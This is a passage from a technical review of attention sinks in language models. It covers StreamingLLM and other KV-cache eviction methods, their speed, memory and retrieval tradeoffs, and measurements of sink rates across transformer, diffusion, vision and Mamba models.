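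The contrast with StreamingLLM, which Xiao and colleagues tested on 4 million tokens, is mostly in speed. Han and colleagues point out that this test fed the model one token at a time. The run by Han's team took 20 hours on a single NVIDIA A100 processor, or about 2,800 tokens per second, a rate that requires processing many tokens at once. That is possible only when the text already exists, not when the model has to write it.

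### Speed and memory

Re-computation also predicts long text well, so the practical case for StreamingLLM depends on how much computation it saves. Xiao and colleagues report that on the first PG19 book, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5.43 with re-computation and 5.40 with StreamingLLM. The traces of evicted tokens that remain in StreamingLLM's cache evidently did not hurt its predictions in this test.

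Xiao and colleagues timed both methods with Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B on a single NVIDIA A6000 processor, using Hugging Face's Transformers library. StreamingLLM was up to 22.2 times as fast per token as the other method. MIT News gives the times for two cache sizes but doesn't name the model.

| Tokens in the cache | Re-computation | StreamingLLM | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 63 ms | 31 ms | 2.0 times |
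| 4,096 | 1,411 ms | 65 ms | 21.7 times |

At the larger cache size, a 1,000-token answer would take about a minute with StreamingLLM and more than 23 minutes with re-computation. At the smaller size, StreamingLLM is only twice as fast, so the 22.2-fold speedup applies to a large cache rather than a typical one.

The measured speed-up is far smaller than the roughly 2,000-fold one that counting attention scores would suggest for a window of 4,096 tokens, because both methods also do a lot of other work. StreamingLLM's time grows linearly with cache size, and the two figures in the table imply about 29 ms of fixed work per token plus 9 ms for every 1,000 tokens in the cache. Xiao and colleagues describe the growth for re-computation as quadratic, but its time rose only 22-fold between these two sizes, a 16-fold increase in tokens. Purely quadratic growth would have made it rise 256-fold. Most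 of the re-computation time probably goes to the feed-forward blocks and other work that grows in proportion to the number of tokens.

The comparison also assumes that a program rebuilds the cache for every token, which is the slowest way to use re-computation. A program could instead let the cache grow from 3,096 to 4,096 tokens, discard the oldest 1,000 and rebuild the rest. At the speeds in the table, each rebuild would take less than 1.4 seconds, or less than 1.4 ms per token when spread over the 1,000 tokens before the next rebuild. Nearly all of the 22-fold advantage would disappear, though the user would notice an occasional short pause and the model would sometimes have fewer recent tokens to work with.

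Han and colleagues tested LM-Infinite against a baseline of this kind, which repeatedly cut the text and reprocessed the rest while the model wrote 10,000 tokens. LM-Infinite scored about 5 BLEU points higher for a similar amount of computation. Keeping the initial tokens therefore also beats occasional rebuilding, but by less than the figure of 22.2 suggests.

StreamingLLM and re-computation use about the same amount of memory for the same window. The four pinned tokens take up only 2 MB of Llama-2-7B's 2 GB cache.

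Han and colleagues measured their savings against dense attention, so their figures can't be compared with the 22.2. LM-Infinite reduced Llama-2-7B's time per generated token from 7.34 to 2.70 seconds on research papers of 32,000 tokens, using one 80 GB A100. Both times are very long, probably because the researchers had to use special memory-saving software to run dense attention at all. Memory per text fell from 33.2 GB to 4.41 GB, a factor of 7.5, which is close to the eightfold reduction in the number of tokens each head attends to.

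## What the repaired cache achieves and what it forgets

A model running with StreamingLLM keeps writing fluent text long after dense attention and window attention have failed. The cache keeps the first four tokens, but the model can no longer attend to later tokens once they leave the cache. How much this matters depends on whether a task needs the evicted text.

### Four million tokens of books

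Xiao and colleagues tested stability by joining the 100 books of the PG19 test set into one text and measuring perplexity over more than 4 million tokens. They tested ten models from the four families, the largest being Llama-2-70B. Perplexity fluctuated at the boundaries between books but stayed stable to the end in every model.

Such a run replaces the recent part of Llama-2's 2,048-token cache almost 2,000 times. Like LM-Infinite's run on 200 million tokens, this is good evidence that the repair keeps working. Because perplexity on a book depends mostly on the last few hundred tokens, however, it is weak evidence of memory. A comparison of cache sizes on 400,000 tokens of the same books shows this.

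| Cache | Falcon-7B | MPT-7B | Pythia-12B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4+252 | 13.61 | 14.12 | 13.17 | – |
| 4+508 | 12.84 | 14.25 | 12.52 | 9.73 |
| 4+1020 | 12.34 | 14.33 | 12.08 | 9.32 |
| 4+2044 | 12.84 | 14.99 | 12.09 | 9.08 |
| 4+4092 | – | – | – | 9.59 |

Quadrupling Pythia's cache from 256 to 1,024 tokens lowers its average loss by only 0.09, and MPT does best with the smallest cache. If a model predicts a book almost as well from the last page as from the last several pages, evicting the earlier chapters can't raise its perplexity much.

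None of the four models did better with its largest cache than with a cache half that size. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the models don't make full use of the context they have. Another possible reason is that the models were trained on too few examples of the longest distances between tokens, since each model's largest cache is as long as its training texts. A training text of 4,096 tokens contains only one pair of tokens that are 4,095 places apart, while a full 4+4092 cache puts every new token at that distance from the first.

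### Questions in a continuous stream

For a test closer to a chat, Xiao and colleagues joined the science questions of the ARC benchmark, each followed by its answer, into one long stream. They fed the stream to the chat versions of Llama-2 with a cache of 1,024 tokens and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the benchmark's answer exactly. Dense attention ran out of memory. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

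| Model | Questions | One at a time | Stream, window attention | Stream, StreamingLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Easy | 71.25 | 3.58 | 71.34 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Challenge | 53.16 | 1.39 | 55.03 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | Easy | 78.16 | 0.25 | 80.89 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | Challenge | 63.31 | 0.34 | 65.61 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | Easy | 91.29 | 0.12 | 91.37 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | Challenge | 78.50 | 0.32 | 80.20 |

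Random guessing on multiple-choice questions would score far higher than window attention did, so those models were no longer producing recognizable answers at all.

In all six comparisons, StreamingLLM did slightly better than asking the questions one at a time, probably because the cache always held a few earlier questions with their correct answers, which showed the model the expected format. Each question contained everything else the model needed to answer it. The test shows that a model still works normally deep into a stream, but it doesn't require the model to remember anything.

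### When the answer leaves the cache

Xiao and colleagues built another test, StreamEval, in which the answer does come from earlier text. The model reads lines of information and answers a question after every ten. In the standard version, the answer is always 20 lines back, which is 460 tokens at 23 tokens per line. That is well inside the cache, and accuracy remained reasonable as the text approached 120,000 tokens.

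They then moved the answer further back and tested Llama-2-7B-32K-Instruct, a version of Llama-2 adapted to texts of 32,000 tokens. They averaged its accuracy over 100 texts with 100 questions each.

| Distance to the answer, in tokens | 4+2044 | 4+4092 | 4+8188 | 4+16380 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 460 | 85.80% | 84.60% | 81.15% | 77.65% |
| 1,840 | 75.30% | 77.15% | 76.40% | 73.80% |
| 2,300 | 0% | 61.60% | 50.10% | 40.50% |
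| 3,450 | 0% | 68.20% | 58.30% | 38.45% |
| 4,600 | 0% | 0% | 62.75% | 46.90% |
| 9,200 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 45.70% |
| 13,800 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 28.50% |
| 18,400 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In every column, accuracy falls to zero as soon as the answer is further back than the cache reaches.

This forgetting is more drastic than the architecture requires, since the cached keys and values still carry traces of evicted tokens. These traces can reach back one window per layer, so with 32 layers and 2,044 recent tokens, they could in principle come from about 65,000 tokens back. In practice, the model recovered no answers from 2,300 tokens back.

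A larger cache lets the model retrieve answers from further back but makes it less accurate at most distances. When the answer is 2,300 tokens back, accuracy drops from 61.60% to 40.50% as the cache grows from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens. With the larger cache, the model has to pick the right line from among many more similar ones.

### Reading a document and cutting it short

Xiao and colleagues compared two StreamingLLM caches with a much cruder method on LongBench, a collection of tasks on long documents. The cruder method, which is the standard procedure for Llama-2-7B-Chat, cuts each input to 3,500 tokens by removing the middle, leaving the first 1,750 and the last 1,750. Both StreamingLLM caches also hold 3,500 tokens. Higher scores are better.

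| Task | Middle removed | StreamingLLM 4+3496 | StreamingLLM 1750+1750 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA | 18.7 | 11.6 | 18.2 |
| Qasper | 19.2 | 16.9 | 19.7 |
| HotpotQA | 25.4 | 21.6 | 24.9 |
| 2WikiMQA | 32.8 | 28.2 | 32.0 |
| GovReport | 27.3 | 23.9 | 26.3 |
| MultiNews | 25.8 | 25.5 | 25.9 |

The ordinary 4+3496 cache did worse than truncation on all six tasks, especially on NarrativeQA, whose questions cover whole books and film scripts. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the loss of important information at the start of the prompt. Pinning the first 1,750 tokens instead of four raised the scores to about the level of truncation.

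The last column also shows how little evicted text contributes. With a 1750+1750 cache, the model processes the whole document, including the middle that truncation removes. It averaged 24.5, compared with 24.9 for truncation, so processing the middle and then evicting it was no better than skipping it.

### Endless text and limited context

With StreamingLLM, a model can process text of unlimited length, but it can still attend to only as many tokens at once as its cache holds. The paper's abstract says that the method lets models generalize to "infinite sequence length", which is easy to misread as unlimited context.

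Xiao and colleagues write that StreamingLLM neither extends a model's context window nor improves its long-term memory, and that it is unsuitable for summarizing long documents or answering questions about them. They recommend it for everyday conversation and short documents. An assistant that has been running since the morning can still respond sensibly to the last few pages of a conversation, but it can't take into account an allergy that was mentioned only at breakfast.

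Training a model for longer texts is a separate improvement from repairing the cache, and the two can be combined. StreamEval's 16,384-token cache was useful only because developers had already adapted the model to texts of that length.

### Adoption in software

Despite these limits, Intel, Hugging Face and NVIDIA quickly adopted the method. Xiao and colleagues also list MLC LLM, software for running language models on many kinds of device, as an adopter. MIT HAN Lab describes a December 2023 demonstration in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, the University of Washington and the company OctoAI generated endless text on an iPhone.

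According to both accounts, developers added the method to their libraries, most recently in early 2024. Neither shows how many people use it or whether current versions of each library still support it. Researchers have continued to pin the first tokens. In their survey, Su and colleagues treat "sink token preservation" as a standard technique in cache compression and in methods that let each token attend to only part of the text.

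### Choosing what to keep by its score

Since 2023, cache size has become a more pressing limit than training length. *BellowsKV* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) describes 128,000 tokens as the usual context window of open models, so many conversations never reach the training length. Later methods try to shrink the cache without losing text the model will need.

One approach gives every cached token a score and evicts those with the lowest. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Random Attention*, describe the main variants in a common notation. H2O, from 2023, adds up all the attention a token has received since it entered the cache. If aₜᵢ is the weight that token t gives to token i, its score at step n is

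sᵢ = aᵢᵢ + aᵢ₊₁,ᵢ + … + aₙᵢ

SnapKV (2024) sums only the attention weights from the last w tokens. It then gives each token the highest score among its neighbors, so that it keeps short passages rather than isolated words.

Suppose ten tokens early in a text each gave 30% of their attention to a name that no token has attended to since, and each of the last 16 tokens gave 5% to a number. If we ignore neighboring tokens, H2O scores the name at 3.0, SnapKV with w = 16 scores it at 0, and both score the number at 0.8. H2O would therefore evict the number first, while SnapKV would evict the name first. Either could evict a token that the next page requires, and neither can recover a token after evicting it.

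In a head with a strong sink, both methods would keep the first token anyway. If that token receives half the attention of each of the last 16 tokens, its SnapKV score is 8, ten times that of the number. Many methods still explicitly exempt the first tokens from eviction. According to Wang and colleagues, SnapKV and two later methods, R-KV and VaSE, keep the sinks regardless of score. The eviction variant of BellowsKV always keeps the first four and last 64 positions of the prompt.

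The exemption matters more when a score depends on something other than attention. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AvoKV-E*, rank tokens by the attention they receive (p), by how closely their key resembles another key in the cache (r), and by the length of their value vector (b). Each rank runs from 0 to 1, and the score is

S = 0.1p − 0.9r + 0.05b

This formula could give sinks low scores in a model such as Llama-2-7B, which has two tokens with massive activations. The two tokens have nearly the same key, so each would count as a substitute for the other, and their values are tiny. With p = 1, r = 1 and b = 0, a sink would score −0.8, close to the minimum, despite receiving more attention than any other token. Yu and colleagues avoid any such problem by giving the first four cache entries an infinite score.

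### A different cache for each kind of head

StreamingLLM gives every head the same short cache, even though some heads need distant text and others don't. *DuoAttention* (2024) divides a model's heads into retrieval heads, which keep the keys and values of all tokens, and streaming heads, which keep only those of the sinks and the most recent tokens.

To sort the heads, the method runs each one both ways and mixes the results with a trainable gate α:

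output = α × (output with all tokens) + (1 − α) × (output with sinks and recent tokens)

Training on synthetic texts sets the gates. A head that copies details from far back needs a high gate, because its output changes when the middle of the text is missing. A head that attends only to nearby words or the sink produces almost the same output without the middle, so its gate can be low. After training, heads with a gate above a chosen threshold become retrieval heads, and the rest become streaming heads.

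If a quarter of the heads were retrieval heads and the others had a 4+1020 cache, a text of 100,000 tokens would need about 26% of the usual memory. A million tokens would still need about 25%, because the retrieval heads' caches grow with the text. DuoAttention keeps access to the whole text but gives up the fixed cache size that makes endless streaming possible.

### Retrieval in newer models

*QEvict* (Garg, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on RULER, a set of artificial tasks on long texts. The tests used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with texts of 32,000 tokens and allowed each method 20% of the full cache. In eight of the tasks, the model has to find one or more "needles", short facts hidden in the text.

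| Task | Full cache | StreamingLLM | SnapKV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding needles, average of eight tasks | 99.6 | 20.9 | 88.5 |
| Following variables through the text | 99.2 | 30.8 | 97.9 |
| Answering questions, first set | 79.8 | 23.4 | 82.4 |
| Answering questions, second set | 54.8 | 39.0 | 52.0 |
| Naming the most frequent words | 94.1 | 93.4 | 70.4 |
| Naming words that recur in a list | 45.2 | 0.0 | 14.6 |

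StreamingLLM kept 20% of the cache and scored 20.9 on the needle test. A model would score about that if it found nearly every needle in the part of the cache it kept and none elsewhere, as happened in Han and colleagues' passkey test.

StreamingLLM lost almost nothing when naming the most frequent words, and did much better than SnapKV. The end of a text is a fair sample of which words are frequent in the whole, while SnapKV's selection is not. This doesn't explain the last row, where StreamingLLM failed completely on what looks like a similar task.

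Garg and colleagues' own method keeps the most important parts of the text at full precision, stores others at two bits per number, and evicts only the rest. It protects five sink tokens. With the same 20% of memory, it scored above 95 on seven of the eight needle tasks, largely because keeping a low-precision copy of a passage is far more useful than evicting it.

Score-based methods can also lose much of the information that a task needs. In *The Gating Mechanism of KV Cache Eviction* (2026), SnapKV removed only half of the cache entries, but it averaged 54.2 on RULER with Qwen3-4B and texts of 8,000 tokens, compared with 92.4 for the full cache. On one of the single-needle tasks it scored 5.6. The best method in that comparison, IndexMem++, averaged 91.8 with the same amount of memory, so half the cache was enough for these tasks, and SnapKV scored poorly because it removed the wrong entries.

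StreamingLLM looks better on ordinary documents. Mai and Kim (2026), in *Reformulating KV Cache Eviction Problem for Long-Context LLM Inference*, gave each head of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct an average of 128 cache entries. Over 16 LongBench tasks, StreamingLLM averaged 38.9, SnapKV 42.3 and the full cache 49.5. Mai and Kim's method, which also accounts for the values and how a layer combines its heads, averaged 45.2.

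When the model in this test had to identify which of many passages a summary described, StreamingLLM scored 99.5, the same as the full cache, even though 128 tokens can't hold the passages. This is probably because eviction began only after the model had processed the whole prompt with dense attention. By then, the last tokens of the prompt had already attended to the passages, and their keys and values could contain the answer. In StreamEval, the program evicted tokens while the model was still processing the input. Scores from the two kinds of test therefore shouldn't be compared, and only tests like StreamEval resemble an endless stream.

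### Long chains of reasoning

Models that reason at length before answering fill the cache mostly with their own text. Wang and colleagues tested eviction on such models using MATH500 (mathematics problems) and GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions). They allowed each head 1,024 cache entries on MATH500 and 2,048 on GPQA-Diamond, plus a small buffer for the newest tokens. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

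| Model | Test | Full cache | Recent tokens only | Whole prompt and recent tokens | Whole prompt and random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | MATH500 | 93.9 | 24.6 | 84.3 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | GPQA-Diamond | 56.2 | 9.3 | 51.9 | 53.0 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | MATH500 | 92.2 | 66.5 | 88.4 | 91.0 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | GPQA-Diamond | 70.7 | 32.3 | 65.8 | 67.8 |

A cache that keeps only recent tokens loses both the sinks and the question, so the fall from 93.9% to 24.6% can't be attributed to either loss alone. SnapKV always keeps the sinks, which helps separate the two effects. Its score on the same problems rose from 70.3% to 82.9% when Wang and colleagues also pinned the whole prompt, so losing parts of the question does harm even when the sinks are kept.

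A MATH500 prompt has about 90 tokens, so pinning all of it turns StreamingLLM's 4+y cache into roughly 90+y and uses almost no extra memory. The original version, which pins four tokens, would presumably score between a cache of recent tokens alone and one that also holds the whole prompt, because it would keep the sinks but not the question. Code prompts are harder to pin because they average 557 tokens, and the longest take up as much as half the cache budget.

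As long as the prompt stayed in the cache, it hardly mattered which other tokens were kept. Keeping a random selection, drawn separately for each head, worked slightly better than keeping the most recent tokens and about as well as the best scoring method. Wang and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, because a model tends to restate the intermediate results it is still using and every head holds its own copy of each token. In a test with planted facts, the model almost never retrieved a fact kept in only one head but nearly always retrieved one kept in several.

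*AbridgeKV* (2026) found larger losses from eviction. On 60 competition problems, keeping only a quarter of each completed block of reasoning lowered accuracy by 7 to 20 percentage points, whether that quarter was chosen by recency, at random or by accumulated attention. Wang and colleagues' random method lost only about 3 points on similar problems with Qwen3-4B, at a similar rate of compression. Wang and colleagues used different models and always kept the prompt, and either could explain some of the gap.

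The same study found that when a needed result is no longer in the cache, the model tends to work it out again. Accuracy alone doesn't measure this extra work. With R-KV, the strongest of the eviction methods tested, the model generated 40% to 69% more tokens than with the full cache and took longer to finish a problem.

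## How general the pattern is across models

Papers often treat three claims about attention sinks as one: that a model's heads put surplus attention on a few tokens, that the first token receives this attention, and that evicting the first token ruins the predictions. Some of these claims can be true of a model when others are false. BERT's middle layers have sinks at the separator tokens, while Pythia has a sink at the first token but still predicts tolerably well after that token is evicted.

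### The sink rate

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, introduced the usual measure, the sink rate. For each head, they average the weight that all t tokens of a text give to the first one:

ā = (a₁₁ + a₂₁ + … + aₜ₁) / t

A head counts as having a sink if ā exceeds a threshold ε, and the sink rate is the share of such heads in the whole model:

sink rate = (number of heads with ā > ε) / (number of heads)

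Gu and colleagues set ε to 0.3 and t to 64 tokens and averaged the result over 100 texts. They acknowledge that no principle determines the threshold, but they wanted one that was strict and did not make the result depend too much on text length.

The sink rate is easy to confuse with the average attention on the first token. The table shows three imaginary models with ten heads each.

| Model | Weight on the first token | Sink rate | Average weight |
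|---|---|---|---|
| A | 29% in all ten heads | 0% | 29% |
| B | 35% in eight heads, 5% in two | 80% | 29% |
| C | 95% in eight heads, 5% in two | 80% | 77% |

Models A and B give the first token the same amount of attention, but A's sink rate is 0% and B's is 80%. Model C has the same sink rate as B, although it gives the first token more than twice as much attention.

This confusion affects a well-known figure for Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in its family. Barbero and colleagues write in their introduction that almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt goes to the beginning-of-sequence token, and also that 80% of the heads form strong sinks. The value in their results is a sink rate of 78.29% at a stricter threshold of 0.8, which means that 78.29% of the heads give the token more than 80% of their attention. The average over all heads must then be between 63% and 96%, so an average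 of 80% is plausible but doesn't follow from the sink rate.

Other definitions of a sink are in use. According to the survey by Su and colleagues, the first token often receives more attention than any other token in 98% of the heads of Llama and similar models. A token can receive the most attention and still have only a small share of the total. The survey also describes a criterion under which a token is a sink if the total attention it receives is, for example, 1,000 times the average. Every token gives out a total weight of 1, so the average token also receives 1. At that threshold, a sink in a text of 4,096 tokens would need about 24% of all the attention, and no token could qualify in a text of fewer than 1,000 tokens.

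### Older model families

Gu and colleagues measured the sink rate of several open models on ordinary text, on random tokens, and on a single random token repeated 64 times. They also compared the base models with their chat versions. All values are percentages.

| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One token repeated | Chat version, ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77.00 | 70.29 | 62.28 | – |
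| Mistral-7B | 97.49 | 75.21 | 0.00 | 88.34 |
| Llama-2-7B | 92.47 | 90.13 | 0.00 | 92.88 |
| Llama-2-13B | 91.69 | – | – | 90.94 |
| Llama-3-8B | 99.02 | 91.23 | 0.00 | 98.85 |

The sink still appears when the input is random, so it doesn't depend on the text making sense. Sink rates also hardly varied across the 17 types of text in the Pile, a large collection of training data. Training a model for chat changed the rate very little, except in Mistral.

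A text made of one repeated token is an exception. Its tokens all have the same value vector, and a weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector whatever the weights. Every token therefore leaves the attention block with the same result as the first token, which can attend only to itself. In Llama and Mistral, this makes every token look like the first token of a text. They all develop massive activations and share the attention, so no head gives the first token more than 30% of its attention. GPT-2 adds a different learned vector at each position, which keeps its first token distinct.

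Gu and colleagues also found sinks in the OPT and Pythia families, even in a Pythia model with 14 million parameters. They describe sinks as universal in models that predict the next token. Their measurements support this for models with standard attention and ordinary input, if "universal" means that every model has some heads with a sink. The share of such heads varies widely between models.

Sinks also take time to develop. Gu and colleagues trained small Llama-style models, with about 60 million parameters outside their vocabulary matrices, on 5 billion tokens. Sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 20,000, and the final sink rate was only 18.18%. When they trained for the same number of steps on text from a much smaller collection, the sink disappeared. A low rate in a small research model may therefore reflect brief training as much as the model's design.

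### Model size and text length

Barbero and colleagues compared three sizes of Llama 3.1 to test their prediction that larger models need stronger sinks. They used 170 prompts and the stricter threshold of 0.8.

| Model | Layers | Heads | Sink rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 45.97% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73.49% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78.29% |

The rate grows with model size in this family, mostly between 8 and 70 billion parameters. In all three models, the sinks are weaker in the middle layers, where more heads seem to do something else.

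Of the families that Gu and colleagues compared, only Pythia tended to have more sinks in its larger models. Llama-2-13B, for example, has a slightly lower sink rate than Llama-2-7B. The threshold could hide part of the effect of model size, because a rate that is already 99% at a threshold of 0.3 can barely increase. To find out, researchers would have to measure more families at several thresholds.

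The length of the test text also affects the rate. Suppose the exponential of a head's score for the first token is always 50 times that for every other token. In a text of 64 tokens, the average weight on the first token is 65%. In a text of 2,048 tokens, it's 9%, because many more tokens share the attention. The head counts as having a sink in the short text but not in the long one, although its scores haven't changed. Gu and colleagues found that measured rates tend to fall as the text gets longer, and fall faster at stricter thresholds.

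Published figures for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models show how much these choices matter. Gu and colleagues report 99% for Llama 3 at 64 tokens, while *ValueDiff* reports 80% for Llama 3.1 at 2,048 tokens with the same threshold. Barbero and colleagues report 46% for Llama 3.1 with a threshold of 0.8. The three figures are compatible, but a reader without these details might conclude that Llama 3.1 has half as many sinks as Llama 3.

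Barbero and colleagues found that small models trained on longer texts had more sinks, but Sun, Canziani and colleagues found a more complicated relationship in larger models. Gu and colleagues instead varied how far back each token could attend during training, and found that small windows prevented sinks from forming.

### Position encodings and the first token

Sinks don't depend on any one way of encoding position. Gu and colleagues trained small models that differed only in their position encoding. The sink rate was 18.18% with rotary embeddings, 20.78% with ALiBi, 20.35% with no position encoding, and 33.13% with learned position vectors, which GPT-2 uses. The model without position encoding can still distinguish the first token through the causal mask, as Llama does.

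The sink's place at the start does depend on training. In another series of experiments, Gu and colleagues changed the first few tokens of every training text:

| Change to the training texts | Sink rate at the first token | Sink rate at the second token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.18% | – |
| Random first token | 27.03% | – |
| Random second token | 20.99% | – |
| Random first and second tokens | 1.98% | 14.08% |

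A random first token strengthened the sink, which is more evidence that the token's meaning doesn't matter. But when the first two tokens were both random, most of the sinks moved to the second. When the researchers put the same token in the second or third position of every text, the sink always formed at that token.

The training objective can also move the sink. Gu and colleagues trained one model with the first five tokens as a prefix that it didn't have to predict. A sink still formed at a single token, but it could be any of the five. So a sink forms at the first position under ordinary training, but a model can use another position if its training makes one more suitable.

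### Sinks at punctuation

Some models also have sinks later in the text. Su and colleagues describe sinks at strong delimiters, such as periods and newlines, and at words with little meaning. They describe these sinks in both standard models and mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their feed-forward blocks. Similarly, Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations at the first period or newline in Llama-2-7B and at words such as "and" and "of" in Mixtral.

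The usual sink rate doesn't count these sinks because it considers only the first token. If a head gave 20% of its attention to the first token and 50% to the latest period, it would count as having no sink. Gu and colleagues' formula can measure any fixed position, but punctuation falls in different places in different texts. Gu and colleagues left these sinks for future work. Until researchers measure them, a low sink rate can mean either that the heads have little surplus attention or that they put it on other tokens.

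### Text models without a causal mask

In BERT, every token can attend to every other, so the first position is no more visible than the rest. Clark and colleagues found in 2019 that BERT's middle layers use the separator tokens as attention sinks. Su and colleagues report similar behavior in RoBERTa, a later model of the same kind.

Diffusion language models also attend in both directions, but they generate text. They begin with a sequence of mask tokens, which stand for missing words, and replace them over many steps. They predict all the masked positions in parallel instead of writing from left to right. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, examined two such models, LLaDA and Dream, and found that their sinks move from step to step. The sink is often a mask token, and the set of mask tokens shrinks as the text fills in. Zhang and colleagues credit the discovery of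 moving sinks to Rulli and colleagues (2025), who also found sinks at tokens for blank space.

Although these sinks move, they resemble those in other language models in having shorter value vectors than ordinary tokens. Zhang and colleagues compared the value vectors of 10,000 sink tokens with those of 10,000 ordinary tokens while the models solved mathematics and programming problems. In LLaDA, the average length was 2.36 for sinks and 7.60 for ordinary tokens. In Dream, the averages were 3.15 and 7.79. The sinks' value vectors are not close to zero, so a head that attends to them probably still adds something to the residual stream.

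Zhang and colleagues suspected that the moving sinks made generation less stable. They trained new diffusion models with and without an added token that every other token could attend to but that could attend only to itself. For a model with 0.5 billion parameters that started from the weights of an ordinary language model, the average score on eight tests was 40.6 without the token and 45.8 with it. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the average was 53.9 without the token and 55.4 with it.

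They also moved the extra token from the beginning of the sequence to the end. On five of the tests, the average was 46.8 with the token at the beginning and 46.6 with it at the end. In a model that attends in both directions, a sink evidently works equally well at either end. This supports the view that the causal mask makes the first token the usual sink in other models.

### Images

A vision transformer divides an image into small patches and treats each as a token. According to Su and colleagues, sinks in these models form at background patches with little information, such as a piece of plain sky. The hidden states of such patches can be unusually long vectors, like the first token's in Llama-2. As with periods and newlines, a model loses little by overwriting what these patches represent.

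This behavior led researchers to add registers, extra tokens that don't correspond to any part of the image. A model can use these instead of background patches. *BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) mentions registers as a response to the same kind of phenomenon that language models show at the first token. The analogy is loose because an image has no natural first patch and a vision transformer normally has no causal mask.

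Vision-language models turn an image into tokens and pass them to a language model along with the text. Su and colleagues report two kinds of sink in these models: the beginning-of-sequence token, which the language model already used as a sink, and visual tokens with little information.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the beginning-of-sequence token could carry useful information. Without retraining the model, they let this token attend to the whole prompt, including the image, in one layer while the model processed the prompt. The token then contained some information about the input when later tokens attended to it.

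With the change, four vision-language models averaged 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points higher accuracy across four benchmarks than with the same step-by-step prompting without it. These gains are about as large as the standard deviations Zhu and colleagues report, so the evidence for an improvement is modest. They also found that the changed token attracted less attention than before. This would make sense if the sink depends on a nearly fixed key, because the hidden state of a token that absorbs information from the prompt varies from text to text.

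### Derived attention in Mamba

Mamba is a state-space model, a kind of language model that processes text without queries, keys or a softmax. It keeps a hidden state of fixed size and updates it with each token. (This state is different from a transformer's hidden states, which belong to individual tokens.) For one channel, meaning one coordinate of the tokens' vectors, the update and the output are

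hᵢ = Aᵢhᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢxᵢ

yᵢ = Cᵢhᵢ

where xᵢ is the input at token i, hᵢ is the state and yᵢ is the output. Aᵢ determines how much of the old state remains, Bᵢ how the new token enters, and Cᵢ what the model reads out. All three depend on the input.

Nothing here is an attention weight, but we can derive something similar by writing out the recurrence. Starting from an empty state, the output at the third token is

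y₃ = C₃A₃A₂B₁x₁ + C₃A₃B₂x₂ + C₃B₃x₃

The coefficient of x₁ is analogous to the third token's attention to the first. Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics*, computed such coefficients for Falcon-Mamba-7B. In the early layers, the coefficients were spread fairly evenly over the text. They became more concentrated on the first token with depth, and that token dominated in the last layers. To calculate a sink rate, the researchers treated each channel as a head, sampled 200 of the 4,096 channels in each layer and adapted the usual formula with a threshold of 0.3. They call their finding the first observation of an attention sink in a state-space model.

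The result is surprising because Aᵢ is always between 0 and 1, so the first token's contribution shrinks with every later token. After 100 tokens, less than 0.003% of that contribution would remain in the state if Aᵢ were always 0.9, but about 90% would remain if it were always 0.999. Channels in which the first token still dominates far into a text must therefore have Aᵢ very close to 1, unless the first token's initial contribution is exceptionally large.

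The usual explanation for sinks doesn't apply to Mamba. The attention coefficients derived from Mamba can be negative and don't have to add up to one, so the model can give an irrelevant token a small coefficient without having to put the leftover attention on other tokens.

Nguyen and colleagues offer a different explanation, modeling the layers as a continuous flow in which each token's vector moves over the surface of a sphere. They prove that, with simplified parameters and from almost any starting point, all the vectors converge on the first token's direction or its opposite. Simulations with fewer simplifications mostly produced similar clusters.

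In the Mamba theory, the first token pulls the others toward itself and makes them more alike. Barbero and colleagues propose nearly the reverse for transformers, with the sink keeping tokens distinct by adding almost nothing to them. Mamba's derived attention maps look similar to those of transformers, but a large coefficient doesn't show that the first token contributes little. If a sink is defined as a token with a large share of attention and little useful content, the evidence for Mamba so far supports only the large share of attention.

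### Attention without normalization

If sinks arise because attention weights must add up to one, removing that requirement should remove the sinks. Gu and colleagues tested this by replacing the softmax with a sigmoid, which turns each score separately into a number between 0 and 1, so a head can give every token a weight near zero.

| Attention function | Weights add up to one | Sink rate | Validation loss |
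|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Yes | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid | No | 0.44% | 3.70 |
| Sigmoid, divided by the total | Yes | 30.24% | 3.74 |

For the model without normalization, the attention weights were divided by their total only when calculating the sink rate, so that the figures would be comparable. Because the two sigmoid models differ only in normalization, comparing them gives unusually direct evidence that normalization is a cause of attention sinks.

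The effect also held in models with 1 billion parameters. Replacing softmax with the sigmoid cut the sink rate from 45.11% to 2.46% and raised the loss slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10. These models are small by current standards, but they show that a language model can work about as well without sinks.

### Lower sink rates in recent models

Most language models still use normalized attention, but several recent ones have much lower sink rates than Llama. *ValueDiff* measured 11 models on 20 prompts of 2,048 tokens each, using the usual threshold of 0.3. The last column shows the average attention weight that all later tokens place on the first token.

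| Model | Relevant design feature | Sink rate | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 80.1% | 59.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 83.5% | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 44.6% | 31.7% |
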